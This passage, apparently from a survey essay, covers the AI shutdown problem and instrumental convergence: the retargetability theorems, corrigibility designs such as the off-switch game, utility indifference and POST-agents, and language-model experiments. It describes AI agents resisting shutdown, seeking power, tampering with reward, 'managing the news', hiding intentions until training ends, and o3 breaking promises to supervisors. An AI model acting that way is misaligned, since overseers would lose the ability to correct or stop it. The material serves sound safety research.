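Turner and Tadepalli trace these results to a property they call retargetability. A decision procedure assigns each option a probability based on some parameter, such as a utility function. Let A be a set of outcomes that involve shutdown and B a set that involve staying on. The procedure is retargetable from A to B if some reshuffling of the parameter turns every parameter setting that makes A more likely than B into one that makes B more likely than A. It is retargetable n times over if n reshufflings do this and no two produce the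 same setting.

The proof extends the swapping argument by matching each setting that favours A with its own n settings that favour B. Every orbit therefore contains at least n times as many settings that favour B as settings that favour A.

The majority therefore grows with the number of alternatives. If the agent can reach n outcomes by staying on for each one it can reach by shutting down, then staying on is at least as likely as shutdown under at least n/(n + 1) of the utility functions in each orbit. This bound is 75% in the example, where a maximiser meets it exactly, and 99% for 99 alternatives. These figures count ties in favour of staying on, and ties make up half the functions in the table's second row.

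The theorem covers more than satisficers and maximisers. An agent that always picks the outcome it values least also avoids shutdown under most utility functions, because shutdown is the worst of the four outcomes under only six of the 24. The theorem also covers an agent that is exponentially more likely to choose better options, one that draws a few options at random and takes the best, and a quantiliser that starts from a uniform distribution over the options. More generally, it covers any rule whose choices depend only on the expected utilities of the available options. TurnTrout concludes that the main difficulty with building agents on expected utility is how easily they can be pointed at different targets, most of which require power, rather than that they maximise too hard.

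The parameter need not be a goal. Turner and Tadepalli include a rule that takes a number from 1 to 6 and chooses death only if the number is 1, so five of the six settings lead to survival even though the rule contains nothing resembling a wish to live.

A rule that always chooses Off, whatever its utility function, is not retargetable, and neither is a rule that always climbs down the nearest ladder. An agent that imitates people is a more useful exception, because it is biased towards what people do and changing a utility function does not redirect it. The satisficer that considers Off first is a partial exception, since its choice depends on the labels of the outcomes as well as their values.

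Incompetence can have the same effect. In the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, a player must cross rooms full of traps to find treasure. DQN, an early deep learning algorithm, never gets out of the first room, so rewards placed elsewhere can't influence what it learns. Go-Explore, a later algorithm, explores much better, and Turner and Tadepalli expect that changing the reward could send it almost anywhere in the level. They speculate that more impressive algorithms will generally be more retargetable, since people can redirect an algorithm that can learn many tasks. If so, the lack of a drive to survive in weak systems should not reassure us about strong ones. TurnTrout adds that researchers could test this by training the same algorithm on many rewards in a simulation and checking how closely its behaviour follows them.

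The tendency described by the theorem is always towards the larger set of options, whether or not those options keep the agent alive. Suppose that four of the five moves available at the start of *Montezuma's Revenge* kill the player and only climbing down the ladder is safe. A rule that is retargetable over the *first move* will tend to choose one of the four fatal moves. Survival belongs to the larger set only if the agent chooses among distant outcomes and knows how to reach them. Turner and Tadepalli accept that retargetability over actions is less worrying than retargetability over outcomes, but think it is also less useful to people who want an agent to get things done.

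### Goals that fit the training

Developers train an agent until it behaves well rather than drawing a parameter at random from its orbit, and this training rules out many goals. In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar (2023) therefore count only the goals that remain. This training-compatible goal set contains every reward function under which the trained agent's choices are optimal in all the states it visited during training.

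One example is CoinRun, a video game in which researchers rewarded an agent for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the end of the level, so the agent's behavior fit both the goal of reaching the coin and the goal of reaching the end. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

Training does not constrain the rewards of states that the agent never visited. If we swap the rewards of two such states, the agent's training behaviour is still optimal, and the new reward function also belongs to the set. Krakovna and Kramar use these swaps to apply the retargetability theorem. They imagine an agent that arrives in an unfamiliar state, from which it can reach only other unfamiliar states. One action is certain to lead to shutdown, whose reward the agent receives once. The agent can return to some of the other states repeatedly and receive their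 reward each time.

If shutdown is the best choice, its reward must be higher, after discounting, than that of any state the agent could visit more than once. Swapping shutdown's reward with that of any such state then makes it better to stay on. With n such states there are n swaps, so at least n/(n + 1) of the goals in the set lead the agent to avoid shutdown.

If nine unfamiliar rooms lie in a row, one step apart, and the agent can stay forever in any of them, the theorem's guarantee depends heavily on the discount rate. With γ = 0.9, even a permanent stay in the ninth room is worth 4.3 immediate visits, so all nine rooms count and the theorem guarantees a share of at least 90%. With γ = 0.5, a permanent stay in the second room is worth exactly one immediate visit, which is not enough, so only the first room counts and the guarantee falls to 50%.

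Krakovna and Kramar list six simplifying assumptions and invite others to relax them. They assume that the agent learns a goal, that this goal is drawn at random from the training-compatible set, that there are finitely many states and actions, that no reward is negative, that the agent is patient, and that it cannot return from the new situation to any state from training. Tarsney places this result among the theorems that can give Bostrom's thesis only limited support because they rely on substantial assumptions about goals or environments.

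The conclusion depends on the assumption about negative rewards. If all rewards were negative, the conclusion would reverse for a patient agent, as it did for AIXI, because the model counts the shutdown reward only once.

The random draw seems the hardest assumption to accept. In CoinRun, the training-compatible set also contains goals such as "reach the end in familiar levels, and in any other level stand beside the first obstacle". There are vastly more patchwork goals like this than simple ones, so a random draw would almost certainly produce one. But the actual agent carried a simple pattern over to the new levels. Learning algorithms evidently favour some compatible goals over others, so whether training leads to shutdown avoidance depends on which goals those algorithms favour.

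The theorem does establish that good behaviour in training cannot by itself rule out goals that lead to shutdown avoidance. Experience of shutdown is the obvious candidate for ruling them out, because the theorem applies only if the agent never encountered the shutdown state in training. If developers shut the agent down regularly and reward it for cooperating, they constrain the value it can assign to shutdown, and the swaps are no longer available. But "accept shutdown" and "accept shutdown in the laboratory" would both fit such training, so the problem seen in CoinRun could recur.

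*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) gives a reason to expect something worse than a random draw. Suppose an agent acquires a wide-ranging goal its developers did not intend, and understands that its supervisors will penalise bad behaviour. It will behave well to avoid the penalties, and the high reward it earns will reinforce the unintended goal. Once it detects that training is over, it can seek power more openly. This argument does not rely on counting goals, but it does require the agent to have the unintended goal and understand supervision before training has given it some simpler reason to behave well.

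### What reward does to an agent

For simplicity, Krakovna and Kramar treat a learned goal as a reward function, though not necessarily the one used in training. In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner (2022) argues that this way of thinking about reward is misleading. He describes reward as something that changes an agent, not a statement of what it should want.

His example is a person who presses a button whenever an AI puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens the computations that led to the act, such as recognising rubbish and reaching for it, and none of these involve the button. If the AI later works out what the button does, it has no habit of trying to get the button pressed. It may even have a reason to leave the button alone, because pressing it would gradually turn the AI into one that presses buttons instead of tidying up.

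Turner calls an agent a "reward optimizer" only if it reliably chooses reward without completing the task over completing the task without reward. He argues that although training selects for agents that get a lot of reward, it selects just as strongly for whatever accompanies reward. If the agent earns reward only at a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training favours agents that go to red objects. Similarly, evolution selected people for spreading their genes, but most people don't live for that. Some learning algorithms have been proven to reach the optimal policy, but the proofs require far more exploration than a real agent could survive, since an AI that tried every action at least once would quickly kill itself.

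All this is a problem for the power-seeking theorems, as Turner eventually accepted. When a critic objected that optimal behaviour in anything like the real world would take infinite computing power, Turner defended the study of optimal policies as a useful simplification. He later wrote that the critic had been right, and that ignoring the point had made his own work much less useful. In his revised view, we can still learn something interesting from the theorems about the internal utility functions that an agent applies to its own representation of the world when it plans, but not about policies that are optimal for a reward function.

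The mathematics is the same whether the function is read as the reward function or as the agent's internal utility function. The link to engineering is much weaker on the second reading, because a developer chooses the reward function but can only hope to influence the internal utility function, if there is one. On that reading, "most reward functions make it optimal to avoid shutdown" no longer implies that most training runs would produce an agent that avoids shutdown.

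Retargetability may restore part of the link. Reward for collecting rubbish might produce an AI that cares about rubbish, and reward for planting flowers an AI that cares about flowers. Neither AI would care about reward itself, but changing the reward would still redirect the trained behaviour. Turner and Tadepalli suggest, explicitly as speculation, that training might work like this, and compare it to changing a person's priorities by altering their reward circuitry. The suggestion applies only if training can give the agent whatever goal the developer rewards, including goals that require power.

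Turner's argument about reward has been disputed. In 2023 he added a note that it addresses model-free policy-gradient methods, which adjust an agent's behaviour directly and do not give it a model of the environment to plan with. *When is reward ever the optimization target*, a question posted on GreaterWrong, reports the writer gwern's objection that a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms do treat reward as the target. An algorithm that plans ahead to find the highest-scoring move is a clear example. Critics also say the argument fails even with this restriction, since a model-free method could train a network that itself learns and plans, and that network might plan for reward.

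TurnTrout returned to the subject after language models had become known for exploiting loopholes in their tasks, for example by writing the expected test answers into a program. He distinguishes this from pursuing the reward signal for its own sake. He stands by his claims that reward is not by definition what an agent wants and that, in realistic settings, reward functions do not represent goals. But he gives up his 2022 argument that reward-seeking would have to develop early in reinforcement learning, before an agent knew what reward was. Language models have already read about reward by then, so training could reinforce thoughts about it from the start. They have also read that clever AI systems pursue reward, and may come to do so themselves.

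He now considers reward optimisation more likely than he did in 2022, but still predicts that standard training will not produce it spontaneously. He would admit he was wrong if a system chose reward over task completion more than 70% of the time, across varied tasks, and tried to influence the reward signal itself without having been instructed or shown how to maximise reward. As evidence, he cites an experiment in which Anthropic's Claude altered its own reward function in only 8 of 33,000 trials. This is good evidence against frequent tampering but weaker evidence about motives because, as he says, different motives can produce identical behaviour and nobody knows how to test reliably for the difference.

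Which argument about instrumental convergence applies depends on how this dispute is resolved. If training produces agents that want reward, Ring and Orseau's reasoning about reward-seekers applies, and those agents have a reason to guard the reward signal. If it produces agents that want rubbish in bins, their instrumental reasons depend on the form of that goal. The goal "no rubbish in this building next year" gives an agent a reason to keep running, while a habit of picking up whatever rubbish is in view need not. Training that rewards both equally does not determine which one the agent acquires.

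### Whether the argument needs a single goal

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, doubts that trained systems have goals of the kind the theory describes. His January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology* begins with a version of the argument that relies on learned habits. In this version, an AI practises on many tasks, such as writing an app, proving a theorem or designing a drug. Gaining power helps with all of them, so the AI learns to seek power and carries the habit into the real world.

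Amodei objects that this tacitly assumes AI models focus on a "single, coherent, narrow goal" and pursue it by pure means-ends reasoning. He says Anthropic's researchers have found them to be far more psychologically complex. In his account, a model picks up a wide range of humanlike motivations, or "personas", from the human writing it first learns to predict. Later training mostly selects among these personas rather than implanting a wholly new goal. It can also teach the model *how* to carry out its tasks, so the model need not work out its methods from its goals alone.

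He rejects the claim that first principles show misalignment to be inevitable, or even probable, but he does not conclude that AI systems are safe. He thinks a model might adopt a power-hungry persona from fiction, or reason from a moral idea to an atrocity. He expects some strange behaviour to be persistent and destructive as systems become more capable.

In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, Zvi Mowshowitz calls the description of a single narrow goal a straw man. He quotes a reply from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued for the pessimistic view, that a superintelligence that wanted 100 things would behave just like one that wanted paperclips. Writers discuss a single goal to simplify the explanation. An agent whose utility function adds up the values of paperclips, staples and giant clocks still maximises the total.

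This is correct as a point about the theory. None of the theorems limits how many things an agent may care about, and Tarsney's utility functions can rank outcomes for any mixture of reasons. A commenter on *On the Adolescence of Technology* at LessWrong argues further that single-mindedness is a conclusion of the theory, not a hidden assumption. If an agent's concerns level off at different rates, nearly everything will end up going to the one that levels off most slowly.

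An agent can appear to balance several goals when it has few resources and to pursue only one when it has many, even though its values have not changed. Suppose an AI values x units of resources spent on gardens at 100 ln x, and y units spent on computers at √y. With 10,000 units in total, it does best to spend 83% of them on gardens. With 100 million units, it does best to spend 2% on gardens and the rest on computers.

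But 2% of 100 million is about 240 times as much as the gardens received before, so they still gain resources even though the other value outweighs them. The result also depends on adding the two values together. If the AI valued the combination at √(xy), it would divide its resources equally at every scale.

Yudkowsky's reply does not address the other half of Amodei's objection, that a system might not choose its actions by comparing their consequences at all, however many things it cares about. Zvi answers that this makes no difference, because an agent guided by virtues would also think it good to grow more powerful, and one guided by rules would agree as far as its rules allowed. But many people regard the pursuit of power as a vice, and the rules could forbid the steps that make power-seeking dangerous. Zvi also expects systems to lose their psychological complexity as they become more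 capable, because he sees it as a way of coping with limitations they will no longer have. That is a prediction about training, and the theorems do not support it.

Defenders of Amodei's position can point to an AI that writes software. It might understand that taking over the world would slightly raise its chance of finishing the program, and still just write the program, because training has shaped it to write code, not to maximise the probability that the code exists. Many people are similarly unmoved by sound arguments for ruthless ambition.

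*Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, a 2026 essay by Byrnes, offers a better reason to think that such restraint might not last. An AI does not accomplish impressive feats by chance, and Byrnes sees only two explanations that work in practice for how it finds the right actions. The AI may imitate people, in which case it will tend to share their scruples. Or it may search for whatever actions would achieve its goals for the future, which makes it ruthless unless its designers find a way to prevent this. He thinks that language models owe their abilities almost entirely to imitation, but that artificial superintelligence (ASI) would require this kind of search.

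To support this, he imagines millions of AI systems sealed in a box for the equivalent of thousands of years, with no new data from outside. Humanity invented language, science and industry in roughly these conditions. To do the same, the systems would need a way to decide which new ideas to keep, and Byrnes thinks it would have to depend on whether the ideas achieved something. Over the centuries, what the systems had learned from human writing would matter less and less.

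A commenter on the essay replies that human inventors also reason about consequences, but most are not ruthless, because they also have social instincts. An AI might learn both together. The same commenter notes that reinforcement learning is a growing part of language model training. If that is right, imitation explains less of what the newest models can do, and by Byrnes's reasoning it also offers less protection. Researchers can study the models to see whether their scruples weaken as their abilities grow.

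## Utility functions designed to allow shutdown

A short horizon or a low ceiling on utility reduces what an agent can gain by staying on, but the agent will still resist shutdown if resisting takes little effort and benefits it soon enough. Some researchers have therefore sought goals that remove the incentive to resist. Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, asks for an agent that shuts down when someone presses a shutdown button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the pressing, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. He proves three theorems which suggest that agents meeting some innocuous-looking conditions will often interfere with the button, even when they have to give something up to do so.

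In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) object to subtracting a large penalty from the agent's utility whenever it interferes with shutdown. They argue that the agent would still have a reason to stay on, so it would search for ways to do so that the definition of "interfering" fails to cover. They compare the penalty to building a cooler into a toaster that burns bread. They want an agent that has no reason to search for such loopholes.

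### A robot that is unsure what people want

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) models a robot whose goal is to do whatever is best for a human, but which is unsure what that is. When considering an action, the robot has three options. It can act immediately, bypassing the human, or switch itself off, which has a utility of 0. It can also defer by proposing the action and waiting for the human to either allow it or switch the robot off.

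Suppose a robot's action is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. A human who always judges correctly will allow the action if it is good and press the off switch if it is bad, which is worth 0, so deferring is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6. The robot doesn't disable the switch because the human knows whether the action is good and the robot does not. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that deferring to a perfectly rational human is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better if the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad.

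The argument works only if the human's choice depends on whether the action is good. If lightning had an even chance of tripping the switch whether the action was good or bad, waiting would be worth only half of 2, and the robot would do better to protect itself from lightning.

Real people make mistakes. If the human makes the wrong choice with probability e, deferring is worth

0.6 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.4 × 10 × e = 6 − 10e

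which is less than 2 once e exceeds 40%. The more confident the robot is, the fewer mistakes it will tolerate.

| Robot's probability that the action is good | Value of acting at once | Value of deferring | Error rate above which it stops deferring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 2 | 6 − 10e | 40% |
| 0.9 | 8 | 9 − 10e | 10% |
| 0.99 | 9.8 | 9.9 − 10e | 1% |
| 1 | 10 | 10 − 10e | 0% |

In this example, the robot stops deferring when the human is more likely than the robot to be wrong. A robot certain of +10 breaks even by deferring if the human is infallible and loses otherwise.

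Sometimes a robot should not let its user switch it off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer its passenger an off switch. They also model a more realistic adult, who errs mostly when little is at stake, and find the same trade-off between the robot's uncertainty and the human's mistakes. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the analysis to arbitrary beliefs and patterns of human error, and *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) finds that if the human is boundedly rational, a robot without uncertainty will disable its switch.

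Designers can't solve the problem by making the robot as uncertain as possible, because a robot with no idea what people want has no basis for choosing which action to propose. The more actions it has to choose from, the less useful it becomes. A robot that keeps learning about people will also become more confident about what they want and defer to them less. This is harmless if its confidence is justified, but it might not be if the robot learned from a faulty model of how people's behaviour reflects what they want.

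Soares and colleagues describe an agent that has the goal of maximising people's inner satisfaction but is unsure what satisfies them. Its programmers expect to correct it by telling it that they are dissatisfied. The agent has a reason to find out whether opiates or stimulants work better, but it would still resist anyone who tried to turn it off to stop it drugging people. Its uncertainty is about how to produce satisfaction, but the mistake was making satisfaction the goal.

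In the game described by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the robot can learn about the action only from the human's decision. They note that a robot with other sources of information might disable the switch, consult those sources, and then decide for itself.

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, thinks the basic idea applies widely. A shutdown request is evidence that carrying on could be disastrous, especially if people can express how worried they are, and an agent that takes this evidence seriously may well want to be shut down. If the agent cares about people's wishes, it may also prefer obeying a request to defying it, even when everything that follows is the same. Thornley's theorem about the button assumes that the agent is indifferent between histories that differ only in this way. Thorstad argues that anyone who expects agents to ignore emphatic requests needs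 to defend the assumption that those agents will be badly confused about human preferences or largely unconcerned with them.

In the off-switch game, the robot defers because its final goal is to serve the human. A paperclip maximiser can infer from a shutdown request that people dislike its plans, but this doesn't help it make more paperclips. The proposal therefore can't protect us from an agent that has acquired some other goal by mistake.

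### Compensating the agent for shutdown

In *Utility indifference*, Armstrong (2010) imagines a person with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the slightest hint of defection. A clever AI would take control of the explosives or the person, unless it didn't care whether the explosives went off.

A fixed reward for shutdown won't reliably produce this indifference. Suppose that normal operation is worth 10 to an agent, that people will press its shutdown button with probability 1/2, and that interfering with the button reduces the agent's utility by 1. If shutdown is worth 4, leaving the button alone is worth 7, but blocking it is worth 9. If shutdown is worth 16, leaving the button alone is worth 13, but making sure that someone presses it is worth 15. Any reward between 8 and 12 removes both incentives to interfere. This range is narrower when interfering takes away less utility,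 and it moves whenever the value of normal operation changes, for instance because the agent wins a lottery.

Soares and colleagues therefore examine a payment that adjusts itself, based on Armstrong's technique. Let N be the utility function for the agent's ordinary work and S one that rewards shutting down properly. The agent acts, sees whether anyone has pressed the button, and acts again. Its overall utility is

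- N, if nobody presses the button
- S + (expected N if nobody presses) − (expected S if somebody presses), if somebody does.

The two expectations depend on the agent's first action but not on what it does after somebody presses the button. So once the button is pressed, the agent can gain only by increasing S, and it shuts down. Before that, it expects the same utility whether or not anyone presses the button, so it won't give up any of N to make a press more or less likely.

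Soares and colleagues show that this design goes wrong in two ways. One is that the agent can gain by arranging to be shut down when it has bad luck. Suppose a coin toss gives the agent 10 on heads and 0 on tails, so watching the toss is worth 5. If the agent builds a mechanical arm that presses the shutdown button on tails, the button goes unpressed only on heads. The expected value of N without a press is then 10, and the agent receives the same amount as compensation on tails, so building the arm is worth 10. Soares and colleagues call this "managing the news". An agent that couldn't reach its own button might commit itself to doing something destructive whenever the outcome was bad, so that people would press the button for it.

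The other failure concerns machines that the agent builds. Suppose it is writing software for construction equipment. Making the equipment stop on command would lower N by 0.01 units, and not doing so would lower S by a million units if someone pressed the button. The agent's compensation would rise by a million to offset that loss, so it leaves the stop function out to avoid losing the 0.01.

Soares and colleagues think that reasoning differently about hypothetical cases might fix the incentive to manage the news. They are less hopeful about fixing the construction equipment problem, because the same compensation makes the agent both careless there and indifferent to the button. Armstrong's own version avoids this failure but leads the agent to take bad gambles, as if it held false beliefs. Soares and colleagues also note that S would be hard to write down. For example, an agent halfway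 through constructing a building could endanger people nearby if it stopped all its machinery at once.

### Making shutdown the goal

Indifference is hard to maintain, so one could instead make shutdown the agent's goal. Goldstein and Robinson (2024), in *Shutdown-seeking AI*, propose AI systems whose only final goal is their own shutdown. The agent can't reach the switch, so it does useful work to get people to turn it off. They argue that developers could potentially implement this with reinforcement learning and that it avoids some of the dangerous consequences of instrumental convergence. They also argue that it provides a tripwire, like the one Martin and colleagues suggested for AIXI, because an agent that broke out of its restrictions would switch itself off, revealing what it could do.

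Martin and colleagues used negative rewards, which make shutdown a way for the agent to avoid further negative reward. Goldstein and Robinson instead make shutdown itself the agent's goal.

The standard objection is that this agent has a reason to misbehave, because people switch off machines that misbehave. Soares and colleagues raise this objection against any agent that values shutdown too highly. The less patient the agent is, the stronger the incentive. Suppose it can work for 100 steps, after which people will switch it off with probability 0.99, or cause an alarming accident within 5 steps, after which people will switch it off with probability 0.95. An agent that doesn't discount prefers to work. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, work is worth about 0.36 and the accident about 0.90, so the agent prefers the accident.

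Goldstein and Robinson claim that their proposal can overcome the worry about manipulation. The tripwire helps with an agent that can easily reach its own switch, since it has no need to frighten people into switching it off. The most worrying case is an agent that can do serious harm but can't get past the lock on the switch. An agent that wanted to remain off, rather than merely to be switched off, might also try to stop people from ever restarting it.

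Thorstad drops the requirement that an agent not cause its own shutdown, since we might want an agent to ask to be turned off before its actions led to catastrophe. But an agent whose only final goal was shutdown would have no particular reason to wait until its actions threatened catastrophe.

### Preferences between lives of the same length

In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, Thornley (2025) tries to get the benefits of indifference without relying on a delicate balance. He observes that the theorems about shutdown assume complete preferences. Roughly, this means that if an agent has no preference between two options, any improvement to one will make the agent prefer it. An agent exactly balanced between a short life and a long one will therefore resist shutdown as soon as the long life gets slightly better.

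But a lack of preference can persist even when one option is improved. Someone might prefer mint ice cream with chocolate chips to plain mint, yet have no preference between pistachio and either of them. No ordinary utility function can represent this, because pistachio would need the same number as both plain mint and mint with chips, which would make the two mints equal.

Thornley proposes that agents should have Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories, or POST. A trajectory is a possible "life" of the agent, and its length is the time until shutdown. A POST-agent may strongly prefer a two-day life with 10 paperclips to a two-day life with 5, but it has no preference between either of these and a three-day life with any number of paperclips. Thornley defines preference by behaviour, so an agent lacks a preference between two options if it chooses between them at random.

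Thornley argues that this does not imply the agent would toss a coin to decide whether to resist shutdown, because in the real world it will never be certain how long it will last, whatever it does. Its options are lotteries that assign different probabilities to the same possible lengths of time, as in his example of an agent that cares only about paperclips.

| Option | Chance of early shutdown | Paperclips if shutdown is early | Paperclips if shutdown is late | Expected paperclips |
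|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow shutdown | 90% | 1 | 3 | 1.2 |
| Resist shutdown | 10% | 0 | 2 | 1.8 |

An agent that maximises expected paperclips resists shutdown. In the example, resisting leaves the agent with one fewer paperclip for any given length of life, and only makes a longer life more likely. Thornley proves that a POST-agent which meets some further conditions will never make this trade. He calls such agents neutral. He expects any competent agent to meet the main condition, just as someone with no preference among the flavours on a prize wheel won't bribe the ice cream seller to bias the spin. Resisting shutdown nearly always takes some time or energy, so neutral agents would nearly always allow it.

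With a few more conditions, the agent picks the option with the highest value of

u₁(X₁) + u₂(X₂) + u₃(X₃) + …

where X₁ is what the option offers if the agent's life lasts one step, X₂ what it offers if its life lasts two steps, and so on. There is a separate utility function for each length, and training puts them on a common scale. The formula omits the probability of each length, so the agent behaves like an expected-utility maximiser that is certain it can't affect when shutdown will happen. It can still invest. Given a choice between earning $1 today and earning $3 tomorrow if it is still running, it compares totals of 1 + 1 and 0 + 3, and waits.

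### What neutrality costs

Thorstad compares this reasoning to a bad argument for not paying taxes: whether or not you go to jail, you will be richer if you haven't paid. The argument leaves out that paying keeps you out of jail. Thornley had already answered a similar comparison, arguing that this omission is a mistake for someone who prefers freedom to jail, but that a neutral agent doesn't prefer a long life to a short one.

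The reply shows that the agent is not inconsistent, but its choices may still leave its owner worse off. In another of Thornley's examples, an agent that manages a user's money can earn $1 honestly or steal $2. If it is still running at the next step, it will earn another $100. It has a 99% chance of still running if it works honestly and a 1% chance if it steals. The user can therefore expect about $100 from honest work and about $3 from theft. The neutral agent steals anyway, because theft yields a dollar more whether or not it is shut down. Thornley points out that people can then shut the agent down and retrain it to care about the law. This is an advantage over an agent that resists correction, provided that nothing irreversible happens first.

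In some cases, a neutral agent would resist shutdown. If resisting successfully would show the agent that it was powerful enough to make 10 paperclips at the second step, the formula gives resisting 0 + 10 and allowing shutdown 1 + 3. Thornley expects such an agent to put as little effort as possible into resisting, since success after a feeble effort would be even stronger evidence of its power. Neutral agents can also manage the news by building a robot that will resist shutdown on their behalf if a coin lands the right way, but Thornley argues that they will usually lose more from such commitments than they gain. A neutral agent might also create other agents that resist shutdown, although exact copies of itself would be neutral too.

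A more general objection is that agents with incomplete preferences can be exploited. Our ice cream customer could swap mint with chips for pistachio, and then pistachio for plain mint, and end up with something worse than the original scoop without choosing against a preference. According to the coherence arguments, a capable agent would notice this and complete its preferences. Thornley replies that it could instead make a plan and stick to it, for example by refusing plain mint after giving up mint with chips. Some philosophers consider it irrational to let past choices matter in this way, but he is interested only in whether we can build agents that do it. His reply seems right, and it removes one reason for an agent to rewrite its preferences, but it leaves open whether training will reliably produce agents that keep to their plans.

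### Training agents to be neutral

Thornley et al., in *Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice*, introduced a reward function for training POST-agents, and tested it on simple agents that collect coins in a small grid. Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, applied it to deep reinforcement learning and language models. The agent plays the same grid many times, and can press a button that delays shutdown. In round i, a coin of value c earns

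λ^(a − (i − 1)/k) × c/m

where λ is a number between 0 and 1, a is how many earlier rounds had the length the agent has now chosen, k is the number of available lengths, and m is the most it could collect at that length. Suppose λ is 0.9, there are two lengths, and the agent chose the long one in the first two rounds. In the third round, the formula multiplies its reward by 0.9 if it chooses long again and by about 1.11 if it chooses short. The agent can't remember its earlier choices, so it can't take turns. The best it can do is to choose a length at random each time and then collect as much as possible.

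On grids they had not seen before, agents trained in this way scored 11% or 18% higher on "usefulness" than conventionally trained ones, depending on the learning algorithm. Usefulness here means the share of coins an agent collects out of those available in a run of the length it has chosen. Thorstad objects that this measure hides the coins an agent forgoes when it chooses a short run. If a short run offers 1 coin and a long one 100, an agent that picks a length at random and then collects every available coin averages 50.5 coins and still gets a perfect score. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that the expected number of coins would be closer to what people ordinarily mean by usefulness.

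The June 2026 version of *Towards Shutdownable Agents* reports results for two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The training prompts described two short and two long courses of action with known results, and the models were rewarded for choosing at random between the best short one and the best long one. Before training, Qwen gave the long options a probability of 99.5% and Llama gave them 79%. After training, both probabilities were within about a percentage point of 50%.

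The researchers then tested the models on 500 prompts of a kind not used in training. As in the paperclip example, a model could give up some of its score at every length to make late shutdown more likely, which raised its expected score.

| Model | Average probability of paying, before training | After training | Prompts on which paying was the likeliest choice, before training | After training |
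|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 62% | 30% | 59% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 42% | 23% | 53% | 0% |

Choosing at random would have moved both averages towards 50%, so the models had not just learned to do that. But they still gave paying a probability of 23% to 30%, whereas a neutral agent would never pay. In a control test where delaying shutdown raised the score at every length, Qwen favoured delaying it, as the theory predicts. Llama did not, so it may have learned something closer to a general tendency not to interfere with shutdown.

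Choosing between options in a prompt is also very different from resisting shutdown in the world. Thornley intends POST as a failsafe for agents whose other preferences turn out badly, so it will be valuable only if it is easier to instil than good preferences. He and his co-authors expect it to be easier, because POST is a simple condition and developers can easily observe which length an agent chose. They have not yet tested this by comparing how well POST and other safety conditions carry over to new situations.

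## Experiments with language models

Researchers have also used language models to test instrumental convergence itself. Their experiments bear on three claims: that avoiding shutdown or gaining resources would help a model with its task, that the model tries to do so, and that it tries because of the task. An experimenter can make the first claim true, for instance by interrupting the model before it has finished, and can observe whether the second is true. The third is much harder to test because the same behavior can have other causes. The model may be imitating the many stories in its training data about machines that refuse to be switched off. A model that ignores a shutdown request may also have misjudged which of two instructions matters more to its user.

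### Comparing stages of training

If practice at earning reward teaches a model that power is useful, reinforcement learning should make power-seeking more common. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) recounts some early evidence for this from Perez and colleagues, who found in 2023 that models with more reinforcement learning from human feedback expressed a stronger preference for avoiding shutdown. But they used questionnaires, which show how a model talks about shutdown rather than how it acts.

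*Evaluating the Paperclip Maximizer* (He et al., 2025) examines whether models trained directly by reinforcement learning are more likely to pursue instrumental goals than models trained on human feedback. Its benchmark, InstrumentalEval, has 76 tasks on themes such as evading shutdown, self-copying and hiding unwanted behaviour. A second language model judges whether each answer contains reasoning towards an instrumental goal. Comparing finished models makes it hard to isolate the effect of training method, because the models usually also differ in size, data and developer.

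*Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson, 2026) avoided this problem by running the same 76 tasks on 16 successive versions of one model, OLMo-3-7B-Think. The model learned first from example answers, then from pairs of better and worse answers, and finally by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), where a program checks answers to problems such as maths and coding. The share of answers with instrumental reasoning was 25% after the first stage and 38% after the second. It peaked at 46% after 200 steps of reinforcement learning, then fell to 12% by the end. In a larger version of the model, the share fell from 36% after the first stage to 22% at the end.

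This counts against the simple claim that more reinforcement learning means more instrumental behaviour, although the figures are rough. The two judge models that scored the answers agreed on only 55% of them at the peak. The first judge's average score, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell only from 0.30 to 0.22 between the first stage and the end. Alparslan and colleagues also cut off every answer at 1,024 tokens, or roughly 750 words. If the later versions had learned to reason for longer, some may have reached the limit before writing anything suspicious.

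The experiment tests whether models express the pursuit of instrumental goals, but it provides little evidence about why they might. It is also a weak test of the argument that models learn to seek power by practising tasks on which power helps. A model doesn't need to survive or control anything to solve a maths problem, so training on maths problems gave it little such practice.

### Learning what the grader wants

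In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) from Apollo Research and OpenAI kept the task fixed and varied what a model believed about reward. They trained two copies of a model, each on a different set of invented documents. In one set, the program that grades the model rewards finishing the task, while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. The other set reverses these preferences. Both copies then had to choose between completing a coding task and keeping a promise to a supervisor.

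| Version of OpenAI's o3 | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards completion | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in reinforcement learning | 40% | 24% |
| Late in reinforcement learning | 87% | 9% |

Both versions come from a training run without safety training, so neither is the o3 that the public used. Training a separate model, gpt-oss-120b, to cheat on tests raised its average shift towards the grader's preference from 33 to 86 percentage points.

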